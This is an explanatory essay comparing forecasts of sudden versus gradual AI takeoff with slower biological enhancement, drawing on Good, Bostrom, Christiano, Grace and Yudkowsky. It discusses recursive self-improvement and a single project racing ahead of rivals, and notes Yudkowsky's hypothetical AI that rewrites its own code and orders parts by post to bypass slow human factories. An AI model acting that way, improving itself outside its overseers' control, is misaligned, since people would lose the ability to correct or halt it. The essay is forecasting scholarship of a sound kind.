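# Sudden or Gradual: Why AI Might Jump Past Human Ability While Biological Enhancement Improves Slowly

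## Takeoff, suddenness and the two routes past human intelligence

There are two broad routes past present human intelligence. Engineers could build machines that think better than people do, or people could raise their own ability through genes, drugs, training or devices joined to the brain, which is called biological enhancement. The period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it is usually called "takeoff". Many writers expect takeoff to be short, perhaps a single leap, but think biological enhancement will need generations to achieve anything comparable.

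The view combines a claim about speed (the takeoff will be short) with a claim about suddenness (it will break from the previous trend). Either could be true without the other, and much of the disagreement about takeoff comes from people using "fast" to mean both.

### From Good to Bostrom

The argument for a takeoff goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one still, and the result would be what Good called an "intelligence explosion". *The Singularity*, a later philosophical analysis by Chalmers, treats this as the basic argument behind all subsequent talk of a technological singularity.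 Good was wrong to think such a machine would more likely than not be built before 2000, but his guess that it would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" looks much better now.

Writers today call the process in Good's argument recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build still better AI. They mostly reserve "intelligence explosion" for the case where this process compresses years of progress into months or less. Good didn't say how fast the process would go, and his argument doesn't establish how long each round of design takes or whether each round is harder than the last.

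In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: superhuman computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, links between person and computer so close that the person counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect. He grouped the network and interface routes as intelligence amplification (IA). He guessed that IA is "a much easier road" than AI because the hardest problems of development are already solved in humans.

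Vinge's account differs from the present contrast between sudden AI and gradual biological enhancement. Most of his IA projects don't alter the brain. They include chess teams of people and programs, better software for group work, and the internet as a joint human and machine tool. He thought IA was the easier route, but he did not expect it to be slow. He thought the transition would probably go faster than any earlier technical revolution and might well surprise the researchers who set it off. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

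The contrast is much plainer in *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who compared five routes: AI, whole brain emulation (copying a particular brain into software), biological enhancement, brain-computer interfaces, and better networks and organisations. According to *SRG 4*, a chapter summary from an online reading group on the book, Bostrom expected emulation and biological enhancement to succeed after enough incremental progress in existing technologies, whereas the path to AI was less clear and "may be discontinuous". He rated brain implants low because surgery carries health risks, the eyes and ears are already hard to improve on as channels, and the brain's bottleneck is probably elsewhere. He rated genetic methods higher because they might produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived. But according to *A Visualization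 of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*, he thought biological enhancement by itself might yield only a weak form of superintelligence.

Bostrom also argued, in The Conversation, that enhancing people would lead machines to overtake them sooner, because smarter people would make faster progress in computer science. Even enhanced people could not keep up, in his view, because the ultimate limits of information processing in hardware are far higher than those of any cortex. He still favoured enhancing people first, so that more competent people would oversee the transition.

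In the comments on *SRG 4*, a reader replaced "machine" with "person" in Good's passage, so that an ultraintelligent person could produce even better people, and so on to an explosion, and asked whether the argument still worked. One reply was that it did, with the same caveats as the original. Another reader objected that a single person, however bright, lacks the time and memory to master every field at once, so "far surpass everyone at everything" is harder to meet than it looks. That is a fair point against the definition, but repeated self-improvement could still continue, since a person would only need to be much better at improving people. If self-improvement is possible in principle on both routes, then the expectation that one will be explosive and the other slow has to rest on quantities Good left out, chiefly how long each round of improvement takes and how much it gains.

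### Three ways to call a takeoff fast

*Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* collects about a dozen usages, three of which matter most. Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long a machine takes to go from roughly human level to strong superintelligence, a level far above the combined intellect of present humanity. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. A takeoff of three weeks seems to fall outside all three categories. Bostrom cared about speed because governments and other institutions would have time to react and to test each system before the next arrives if takeoff took decades, but not if it took days.

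Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defines takeoff speed by the growth of world output. A takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast if the one-year doubling happens without an earlier four-year doubling. Even a slow takeoff would mean rapid growth, since output that doubles in four years grows about 19% a year, while at 3% a year doubling takes more than two decades. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes Christiano's reasoning behind the definition, which is that merely very powerful AI will come before incredibly powerful AI and will already have large effects. If output never doubles within a year, there is no takeoff in Christiano's sense.

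Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, measured suddenness against the earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above what extrapolation would predict. Its size is the number of years of past progress that it delivers at once. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives an example. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year, and a new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units is a hundred years of progress at the old rate, but five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of 100 or more large.

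The result of that measurement depends on how progress is measured and which curve is extrapolated. Nuclear weapons were a discontinuity of about 7,000 years in energy released per weight of explosive, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per unit of cost. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if growth was already hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate itself had been rising. The choice of curve matters for AI because the growth rate rises in an intelligence explosion. AI Impacts notes that a feedback loop is not strictly a discontinuity, since each step is only a little quicker than the last, although it could look much like one to the people living through it.

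A hypothetical history illustrates the differences. World output doubles over the four years from 2031 to 2034 as imperfect AI systems spread through the economy, with annual growth rising from 10% in the first year to 30% in the fourth. Output first doubles within a single year in 2036. In January of that year, a laboratory's system reaches roughly human ability in every field, and four days later its successor is strongly superintelligent. The best score on the most widely followed test of research skill had been rising by 10 points a year, but it rises by 150 points in those four days.

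This takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition, because the four-year doubling came first, and fast by Bostrom's. By Grace's, it contains a discontinuity of about fifteen years. If the four days were eighteen months instead, and the scores rose along a curve that had already been steepening in the same way for years, the takeoff would still be slow by Christiano's definition, but it would be moderate by Bostrom's and have no discontinuity by Grace's. A takeoff is gradual (or continuous) if it has no step that would have taken many years at the earlier rate, even if it lasts only eighteen months.

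A gradual takeoff may even finish sooner than an abrupt one. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that in a smooth takeoff AI systems help with AI research throughout, whereas in an abrupt one nobody applies AI seriously to AI development until near the end. The essay only weakly expects the smooth takeoff to finish sooner, and that depends on the early help being useful. But this is enough to show that evidence for a smooth takeoff is not evidence that there will be plenty of time.

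### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

Bostrom's reasoning about speed runs through a simple ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort and skill that people or machines apply to making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If optimisation power is 10 and recalcitrance is 5, in arbitrary units, intelligence rises by 10/5 = 2 a year. Doubling the effort or halving the difficulty raises that rate to 4, and doing both raises it to 8.

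*Superintelligence 6* (Grace, 2014) lists Bostrom's reasons for thinking that recalcitrance might be low for AI. A single missing insight might turn up when everything else is ready, a capable system could read what humanity has already written, and a project could buy much more hardware. Bostrom also expected optimisation power to rise, at first because a human-level system would attract money and talent, and later because the system's own work would drive most of its further improvement. He called the point where this begins the crossover. Beyond it, a smarter system would mean more effort going into the next one, so growth would be self-reinforcing. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely and that a slow one could not be ruled out.

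Grace uses Google's search engine to illustrate how far an ordinary technology is from crossover. Suppose Google makes the engine 10% faster to use, and its own staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. The improvement saves them 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement comes about 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback loop is negligible. For it to matter, the product would have to do most of the work that goes into making it.

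The same ratio implies slower progress for biological enhancement. Better public health and diet run into steeply diminishing returns. Drugs do too, though a few easy gains may remain because the field has had little attention. Recalcitrance is U-shaped for genetic methods, because improvement gets easier as the techniques mature, then harder once the best options are gone. Falling difficulty, one of the two accelerators, can therefore speed up progress for a while. The other accelerator works only after a long delay, because the cleverer people who could do better genetics have to grow up first. In Bostrom's account, that delay limits the overall rate however good the techniques are.

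Grace points out that the ratio is true by definition, so any prediction from it depends entirely on what one believes about its two terms. She thought Bostrom's argument did not succeed. She also tested the assumption that more effort means more progress by looking at renewable energy, where government funding rose sharply around 1980. The measures of technical progress she found show surprisingly little sign of the surge, and some are close to straight lines. As she says, this was a quick look at one technology, but it suggests that money and attention are a poor proxy for optimisation power, and Bostrom's argument about the period before crossover relies on them.

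### Training, running and the IQ scale

A round of improvement in today's AI usually means training a new model or training an existing one further. Today's models are neural networks, which are very large collections of numbers that turn an input into an output. During training, a program gradually adjusts those numbers to improve the outputs on many examples or tasks. Training can take thousands of chips weeks or months, and it produces a file. Running the model means using the finished numbers to turn new inputs into answers. Compute is the computing power used for training models, running them and doing research experiments.

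AI Impacts distinguishes between finding a workable design, training a particular system and running it, and supposes that each stage takes much more computation than the next. If so, the chips that trained a system can then run a great many copies of it. Bostrom (2009) notes in *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as his later book, that each copy can start with all the knowledge of its predecessors. Every child, enhanced or not, has to be educated from scratch, which takes about two decades.

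AI training also shows how progress can be both smooth and fast. A commenter on the essay about the term "slow" takeoff supposes that superintelligence takes 10³⁴ arithmetic operations to train, and that the first AI able to transform the economy takes 3 × 10³³. Even if ability rose smoothly with compute, the two would arrive only about a year apart, because compute can grow about threefold in that time when spending on it is rising quickly.

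Forecasts for the biological route mostly come in IQ points. Test makers set the IQ scale so that the average score in a reference population is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, is 15. About two thirds of people score between 85 and 115, roughly one in 44 scores above 130, and about one in 740 scores above 145. IQ measures where someone stands relative to other people, not an absolute amount of intelligence, so a person with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as one with an IQ of 70. Very high scores mean little because there are too few people at that level to rank against.

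Machines have no agreed place on this scale. A model can answer the questions on an IQ test, but the score is informative for humans because people who do well on those questions tend to do well at much else, and a machine's abilities may not correlate in the same way. *SRG 4* lists how to measure intelligence in non-human systems among its open research questions. A reader of Grace's summary asked whether one computer is twice as smart as another because it takes twice as many square roots in the same time, or smarter by some fixed amount because it can forecast the weather a few days further ahead. Vinge raised a similar problem when he asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight in a thousand years.

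The "intelligence" in Bostrom's ratio has no unit either. A forecast that embryo selection will add ten IQ points and a forecast that AI will double in ability within a year cannot go on the same graph unless someone invents a common scale. Even for AI alone, the choice of scale can make the same progress look smooth or abrupt.

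## The case that AI will jump past human ability

The best-known advocate of a jump is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In late 2008 he debated the idea on a blog with the economist Robin Hanson, and the exchange later became a book. Hanson expected AI to change the world as farming and industry had, with many people adding improvements over decades. Yudkowsky expected a much faster change, which *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* puts at a few hours to a few years, depending on where one starts counting.

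In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) described a typical case in which a company, university or government develops an AI until it starts a chain of self-improvements that doesn't level off. The trigger might be a new idea, or just running existing methods on far more computing power. He was very unsure how long the AI would then take to reach superintelligence, allowing for anything from seconds to years. He was surer that the gains would come from better software and from hardware the AI already had or could quickly rent, without waiting for new chip factories.

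Yudkowsky still holds this view. In 2025 he published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, MIRI's president. The book's online supplement includes a page titled *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, where the answer given is "Probably". A review in Lawfare lists three questions that the book leaves open, including what happens before the first superhuman AI. Bostrom was more cautious from the start. He described finding a single missing insight as one of several ways that AI might suddenly become easy to improve, and he did not rule out a takeoff lasting decades.

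### One missing component

Yudkowsky argues that the first transformative AI may come from somebody finding out how to make a machine truly intelligent, and not from enlarging an existing model. His example is the Wright brothers, who built the first aeroplane that flew rather than giving a failed one four times the wingspan. Such a discovery would produce a jump only if general intelligence depends on something that present systems lack, the other parts are ready or easy to supply, and no partial version of the missing piece provides most of the full version's benefit.

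Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), makes the fullest recent argument of this kind. He thinks the human cortex runs more or less one learning algorithm, repeated across about 100 million similar units. The instructions for building a brain fit in a fairly small genome, and people invented farming, computers and rockets without any change to the brain's design. Byrnes infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core. He thinks large language models (LLMs), the networks trained on text that power today's chatbots, don't have this core and never will.

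Once a system with that core does anything impressive, Byrnes expects superintelligence to need at most about 30 more person-years of research. The *AI 2027* scenario, in which LLMs cover the same ground, assumes millions of person-years. Byrnes expects the gap between the first impressive result and superintelligence to last at most two years, and he allows that a single training run might pass both points in the same week. He compares this to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. Most of the work was in reaching the level of a skilled human, and going far beyond it took little more. His account doesn't require AI to improve itself. In Bostrom's ratio, recalcitrance falls sharply while optimisation power stays the same.

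The obvious objection is that somebody would have found such a component by now, or at least a poor version of it. Christiano (2018) makes the general argument in *Takeoff speeds* that a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself, so the worse version comes first. Byrnes grants that valuable technologies rarely go overlooked for years, with exceptions such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that had gone unsolved despite a million-dollar prize, even though its proof might turn out to be elegant in hindsight.

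Byrnes argues that LLMs get nearly all their power from imitating human text, which takes them quickly up to existing human knowledge but gives them no clear way past it. He also expects them to be no more than a handy tool, like a search engine, for researchers looking for a better kind of AI. LLMs have since helped to solve open problems in mathematics. These results make it seem less likely that LLMs are limited to existing human knowledge, though they don't establish that current methods lead to superintelligence. They also make it more likely that existing AI will help find whatever is missing. In that case, the new component would arrive when AI was already changing the world quickly.

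A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* objected that LLMs have a simple core too, which a 30-page guide could convey, yet they took many years of research to reach their present level. Developers might also combine a new method with existing models, which would smooth the transition. Byrnes replies to gradualists in general that smooth progress would require something slow to fix that holds the system back from superintelligence while still letting it do impressive things, and he can't see what that would be. But this is weak evidence that no such bottleneck exists, because nobody has built the technology yet. The history of LLMs suggests that the bottleneck could be a long series of engineering problems that only turn up when people try to make the technology work. Byrnes expects most of that work to come earlier, while the new approach still looks irrelevant, and his prediction of a jump depends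 heavily on this.

### From apes to humans

Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains and have much the same gross anatomy. Only a few hundred thousand generations separate the two species, yet only humans have developed writing and traveled to the Moon. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* adds that the step from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees also involved roughly a fourfold increase in neurons, without comparable consequences. AI progress might be similarly uneven. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, had about a hundred times as many adjustable numbers as its predecessor. Most increases of that size might bring modest improvements, but one might produce a system of a different kind.

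Yudkowsky also draws a narrower conclusion from human evolution: intelligence did not become steeply harder to improve as it rose. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it took to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He finds another clue in the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work on 19%. If extra thinking were worth little, later generations would keep the smaller brain and spend the energy elsewhere. But brains grew as their design improved, so extra thinking must have been worth the energy. Yudkowsky admits that this is very weak evidence of how large the returns were.

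Christiano replies that evolution was hardly selecting for the abilities in question. Chimpanzees faced pressure to be good at living as chimpanzees, which has little to do with designing technology, doing science or building up a culture, so simple changes that would have made them much better at those things could go unused for millions of years. AI developers, by contrast, constantly optimise for usefulness, so they should pick up such changes as they become available. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* compares the chimpanzee to a company that designs excellent products but forgets to set up a sales department. Its sales would leap once it opened one, but few companies make that mistake.

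*Continuing the takeoffs debate* addresses both halves of this reply. It puts 50% on the claim that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and only 30% on the claim that people will continually pursue every simple, powerful change to their AIs. These figures are guesses, but the paper gives reasons for them. Culture may become useful quite abruptly even if no simple change has been overlooked. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill passes through about 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 learners before it is lost. At 95%, it passes through about 20, so a small gain in memory or imitation can double how long knowledge lasts.

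Developers also overlook important ideas. The field dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in *Perceptrons*. Today automatic training works out most of a network's details, which its developers understand poorly, so they could easily miss another important idea. They may also train for whatever is easiest to measure and get abilities that aren't quite what they wanted, which is roughly what evolution did. The longer an idea goes unnoticed, the more computing power may be available to exploit it when somebody finds it.

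Yudkowsky accepts that generality should develop along a somewhat different curve when people aim for it. But he points out that brains selected for chipping handaxes and outwitting neighbours turned out to be general enough to build nuclear power plants, and he argues that nobody can be confident that a 95% version of that generality comes first. That is a reasonable case for uncertainty, but Christiano has the stronger argument. The ape comparison shows that a small change in design can have enormous effects, but it is much weaker evidence that such a change would come as a surprise in a field where thousands of people are looking for it.

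Part of the human advantage may also come from language, which lets people add to each other's knowledge, and a species can cross that threshold only once. Yudkowsky replies that humans may be only 1% of the way over it. People still can't transfer a complete skill from one head to another, but AI copies might be able to. He acknowledges that such claims are hard to confirm or refute from growth records.

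Only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to study how easily it did, so this selection effect could make intelligence look easier to evolve than it is. Yudkowsky discusses an analysis of this problem by Carl Shulman and Bostrom. If intelligence required several extremely improbable evolutionary steps, they should be spread roughly evenly over the history of the planets where it evolved. The few million years between *Australopithecus* and modern humans are too short for one of those steps. The selection effect could therefore hide a great difficulty in evolving mice or apes, but probably not in getting from apes to humans.

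### The narrow human range

Yudkowsky proposes a scale of intelligence that runs from a rock through a bacterium, a spider, a lizard, a mouse and a chimpanzee to a human. All humans sit close together on this scale. They share one brain design, and the mathematician John von Neumann, whom many contemporaries thought the cleverest person alive, did not need a brain twice the average size. A machine that improves steadily on this scale could spend decades below the least intelligent human and then pass the most intelligent one soon afterwards. People tend to picture a shorter scale, from the "village idiot" to Einstein, and an AI below the bottom of that scale looks stuck, however fast it is improving.

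*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* illustrates this with an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. In the year its IQ goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a minor paper about a benchmark. In the year it goes from about 66 to 200, the AI transforms society. The example has to treat IQ as an amount of intelligence, which it isn't, but it explains how people could experience smooth progress as sudden.

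The argument assumes that AI progress won't slow down near the human level. Yudkowsky sees no reason why progress should become much harder at that point, and he thinks human minds are far from the best possible design, since most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. But Byrnes's point about imitation is a reason to expect a slowdown. A system that learns from human writing has plenty of examples of human-level thought and none of anything better. Developers can get around this in fields such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answers. It is harder to do so where nobody can easily tell a brilliant answer from a good one.

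A small difference in brains can also be a large difference in engineering effort. Chess programs took about three decades to get from ordinary club play to beating the world champion in 1997. Go programs progressed faster, and Yudkowsky counts AlphaGo as a real break from earlier ones. He would also say that chess programs are a poor guide to general intelligence because the way they play doesn't carry over to anything else. That may be right, but LLMs are far more general, and they too are well above human level at some tasks and below it at others. If a machine crosses the human range in different years for different skills, there may be no single moment when it passes people. The narrowness of that range is therefore an argument that AI will cross it quickly, but by itself it gives no reason to expect a break from the trend.

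### Gains that pay for further gains

People could not use what they gained from farming, science and computers to give themselves faster neurons or a better cortex, so they kept the same kind of brain. An AI that was good at computer science could use its gains to improve its own mind, and Yudkowsky therefore expects its growth to be much steeper than anything in human history. His argument adds economics to Good's, and the result depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next.

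Yudkowsky borrows a number from nuclear physics to describe it. In a pile of uranium, *k* is the average number of neutrons that one neutron leads to in the next generation. Below 1 the reaction dies out, and above 1 it grows. For AI, *k* stands loosely for how much further improvement each unit of improvement makes possible. He describes three outcomes:

- **Fizzle (*k* below 1).** Each gain costs so much more than the last that self-improvement peters out. Suppose that 1,000 units of work buy log₁₀(1,000) = 3 units of improvement. Putting those 3 back into the work buys log₁₀(1,003), or about 3.001, and further rounds add almost nothing.
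- **Combustion (*k* slightly above 1).** AI speeds up growth, but gradually and across the whole economy. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, who predicted that world output would come to double every month to every year.
- **Explosion (*k* well above 1, with short delays).** One system improves itself far faster than its surroundings can respond.

Delay matters as much as *k*. In the first self-sustaining human-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes only because 0.6% of them were released late. With the same *k* from the immediate neutrons alone, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about investment. A return of 0.1% an hour, reinvested for a year, multiplies the original sum about 6,300 times, far more than an investment that returns a hundredfold in a year.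 An AI would therefore have strong reason to rewrite its software before waiting for a chip factory.

Christiano objects that an AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before one that is great at it. If so, *k* rises gradually, and growth accelerates without a sudden jump. Yudkowsky replies that a self-improving mind should either get stuck or break through, with only a narrow band of cases in between, because a mind that can improve itself at all gets better at doing so. But his argument is about a mind working without outside help, and no AI works that way today. Human researchers help each system through the narrow band, and the system takes on a growing share of the work as it improves, so the feedback can be powerful and still start gradually.

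The supplement to the 2025 book also uses the nuclear comparison. It accepts that the length of task AI can complete has risen along a smooth exponential curve, but warns that a smooth change in one quantity can still have violent results. That is true, but the crossing itself need not be violent, since the reaction in the Chicago pile took two minutes to double after *k* passed 1. For the reinvestment argument to give a sudden step, *k* would have to jump from below 1 to well above it, which requires a missing component or something like it. Whether AI research returns enough to keep *k* above 1 at all has to be measured.

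In 2008, Hanson questioned whether one AI would keep the gains for itself, since it is small compared with the world economy and useful ideas spread. Yudkowsky agrees that ideas spread between countries. China grew faster than Australia because it could import knowledge that others had already produced. But chimpanzees never caught up with early humans, because the genetic improvements did not cross between species. He leans towards one project pulling ahead, mainly because he expects the returns to be very large. If a simple trick gave its finder superintelligence within five seconds, nobody else would find it in the same five seconds. He concedes, however, that the makers of open-source chess programs progressed faster by sharing their improvements, and that this moved him significantly towards taking Hanson's view seriously.

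### What software has that brains lack

The ape comparison and the narrow human range are facts about brains. If a small change to a brain can have enormous effects, that is as encouraging for genetic enhancement as for AI. The case for expecting a jump only from machines has to rest on what engineers can do with software but not with people.

An AI can run faster than a human brain. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a processor carries out billions of steps. If humans had talked without pause for 150,000 years, making one remark every five seconds, they would have made about a trillion remarks. Yudkowsky estimates that a single processor from 2013 could carry out a hundred times that many steps, one after another, in a day. This comparison supports only an advantage in speed, because a faster mind of the same quality does the same things sooner.

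Even an AI that thinks quickly may have to wait for physical equipment, as particle physicists wait for accelerators and astronomers for telescope time. Yudkowsky replies that most laboratories close at night, so their researchers must be the bottleneck more often than their instruments. He also expected that an AI able to predict the structure of proteins could soon design molecular machines, order the parts by post and avoid relying on slow human factories. AlphaFold, a specialised program from Google DeepMind, has since largely solved structure prediction for single proteins. No such machines have followed, so going from predicting proteins to building molecular machines takes longer than his scenario suggests.

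Copying an AI system adds workers without the two decades it takes to raise a person. As soon as one system matches a good researcher, its owners may be able to run thousands of copies, which would suddenly increase the amount of research even if the system was only slightly better than the last. The increase would be smaller if thousands of copies of the previous system were already at work. Yudkowsky would rather have larger or faster minds than more minds, and better-designed minds than either, since no number of chimpanzees can match a human's intellectual output.

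Copies can also pool what they learn, which speeds up their progress. But when rival projects share what they learn, any one of them is less likely to jump ahead, because the others catch up.

Direct editing is the advantage that best supports a sudden jump. Engineers could add a missing component to a design and give it to every copy at once, while a newly discovered algorithm can't be installed in a human brain. But Yudkowsky was imagining an AI that rewrites its own source code. Most of a modern network's abilities are stored in numbers that nobody can read as code, and a major change to the design usually requires another long training run.

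Hardware can also make a sudden jump possible. The birth canal limits the size of a baby's brain, but a program can run on as many chips as its owner can get. Yudkowsky worries about a group that gets promising results and then reruns its system with a hundred thousand times as much computing power, which might push *k* past 1 at once. This can only happen if there is a great deal of available hardware that nobody has yet used for the purpose.

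### What the case has to assume

A fast takeoff requires a good deal of room for improvement above the human level, and each further gain must take a manageable amount of resources. Most of the progress also has to be possible with chips, data and instruments that already exist. If every round of improvement has to wait for a new factory or a long experiment, AI may still go far past human ability, but it will take years or decades.

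A sudden takeoff also requires either that partial versions of the decisive advance be nearly useless or that developers fail to notice them. A single project can pull away from its rivals only if they can't copy the advance in time.

Some familiar parts of the argument are optional. Good began with a machine that outdoes everyone at everything, but Yudkowsky guesses that the process could start well below the level of a fast AI von Neumann, provided the system is good at computer science. He also doesn't rely on chips continuing to improve. Byrnes doesn't rely on self-improvement, because he thinks an AI able to do excellent AI research would already have passed the critical point.

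Yudkowsky also gives the next advance in AI much less than a 50% chance of setting off an intelligence explosion, because researchers keep building systems that are cleverer than earlier ones or search more possibilities, and none has set one off yet. He thinks it much more likely that one of these advances will do so over the coming decades. The most doubtful assumption is that partial versions are nearly useless. LLMs were useful long before they could match people in all areas, and they improved through many releases. A jump from here would need either a different kind of AI or one improvement that matters far more than all those before it.

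## The case that AI will improve gradually

Gradualists expect AI to advance through a long series of improvements, each too small to count as a break from the trend. Most of them think these improvements will eventually take AI far past human ability, but they disagree widely about how long that will take.

Paul Christiano and Tom Davidson, who has built several mathematical models of takeoff, expect progress to be continuous but to become very fast. Robin Hanson and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expect slower change, spread across the whole economy. These views can lead to very different forecasts. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. Eleven days later, in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave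 2040 as his median estimate for full automation.

Christiano's forecast is hard to reconcile with his 2018 definition of a slow takeoff, which requires world output to double over four years before it first doubles in one. Output is growing far more slowly than that. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and output doubled within a year soon afterwards, the takeoff would be fast by his definition. He could still be right about the core of his argument, that each system will be only somewhat better than the one before.

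### Worse versions come first

Christiano reasons roughly as follows:

1. A slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the technology itself.
2. Somebody will therefore build a slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI before anybody builds the real thing.
3. The worse version will already be enormously valuable. It will bring economic growth almost as fast, and military power almost as great, as the real thing would.
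4. Because it is valuable, many groups will compete to build it, and the same is true of the version before that one. Competition fills in the intermediate steps, so no project finds a large step left to take by itself.

Suppose an AI that fully replaces a good engineer would earn $100 billion a year, one that does 80% of the job would earn $40 billion, and one that does half would earn $10 billion. A company then has good reason to build the AI that does half the job, even if it has no idea how to build a full replacement, and the revenue pays for the next attempt. A rival that aimed only for the full replacement would have to spend for years without selling anything, and then beat companies that had been improving their products the whole time.

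The third step is the vulnerable one, because a small shortfall in performance can remove most of the value. An aeroplane that is 5% too heavy to take off is easier to build than one that flies, and it comes first, as steps one and two require, but it has almost none of the value.

Christiano claims that AI will improve smoothly in usefulness, which developers pursue directly. Features that nobody is trying to improve, he says in a passage that Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discuss, change rapidly all the time. He answers the comparison between apes and humans the same way, since evolution was not trying to make chimpanzees useful. His claim can be tested against history, where jumps should be common in measures that few people care about and rare in the ones that attract the most effort.

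### Jumps in past technology

AI Impacts studied how often technologies jump. Its researchers collected suspected cases from their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from the public. For each case they looked for a quantity with usable historical data, such as the length of the longest bridge span or the amount of cotton one person could clean in a day. This gave them 38 trends in about 21 areas. They measured each jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equaled, and called it robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to make the departure convincing.

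Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump worth ten or more years of earlier progress. Twelve had a robust jump worth at least a century, and ten events produced all of these large, robust jumps. Because the researchers looked for technologies that seemed likely to have jumped, 12 in 38 is closer to an upper bound than an average. The bound is rough, since they followed some trends for only a short period and may have missed jumps outside it.

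*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events: the Pyramid of Djoser, the *Great Eastern*, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun, nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental missile and a superconductor discovered in 1987.

Several of these cases support Christiano. The Paris Gun, which Germany used in the First World War, fired shells about 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was around one mile. It was inaccurate, carried a small payload, wore out its barrels, and was meant mainly to frighten Parisians. Gunmakers could perhaps have built something like it earlier, but nobody had much reason to want such altitude. The first Atlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words. For a short message, this was a jump equal to about two thousand years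 of progress at the earlier rate, but a ship would have been quicker for anything longer than about 1,400 words.

The wider figures show the same pattern. Grace separates features of products, such as the size of a ship, from measures of overall performance or value. Product features averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, including jumps that weren't robust, while all other measures averaged 0.7.

The Atlantic flight fits the gradualist case less well. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly as fast as the record-breaking ocean liners of 1909, but it couldn't fly far enough to compete with them. Aeroplanes gained speed and range over the next 16 years, but the gains in speed didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when an aeroplane could finally cover the 1,600 miles or so of ocean. It crossed about four times as fast as the best liner,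 so the record jumped in a single day.

Something similar could happen with AI. A system that needs a person to correct it every few hours can become faster and cheaper for years without being able to run a long research project alone. Once it no longer needs correcting, it can suddenly do whole projects at that speed. But such a jump doesn't have to be a surprise. Short-range aeroplanes were useful well before 1919, and anyone who followed their range and speed could have seen the Atlantic crossing coming. Grace says the same of the intercontinental missile.

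### What nuclear weapons show

Over about a thousand years, explosives went from roughly half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Grace gives four possible explanations for the jump. The bombs used a newly discovered source of energy, and a chain reaction needs a minimum mass of material. The Manhattan Project also spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, and by the time anyone understood such a weapon was possible, it was already well worth building on a huge scale.

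The last of these is a direct exception to Christiano's argument, because competition can't produce the intermediate steps towards something that nobody thinks is possible. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* points out that even physicists generally didn't expect nuclear weapons a few years before their first use. AI is different because many well-funded companies are openly trying to build machines that outdo people. These companies could still all overlook the same idea, but lack of interest in the goal wouldn't be the reason.

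AI Impacts suggests a reason why the cost of explosive power didn't clearly jump when power per kilogram did. Progress may be continuous in the measures people care about most, because they search hard for improvements there and find many small ones. I expect this is often true, but it also makes gradualism easy to defend, since a determined gradualist can nearly always find some measure that didn't jump. The jump in power per kilogram still allowed a single aircraft to destroy a city. Similarly, an AI system could be on trend in cost per task but far above it in some ability that decides a conflict.

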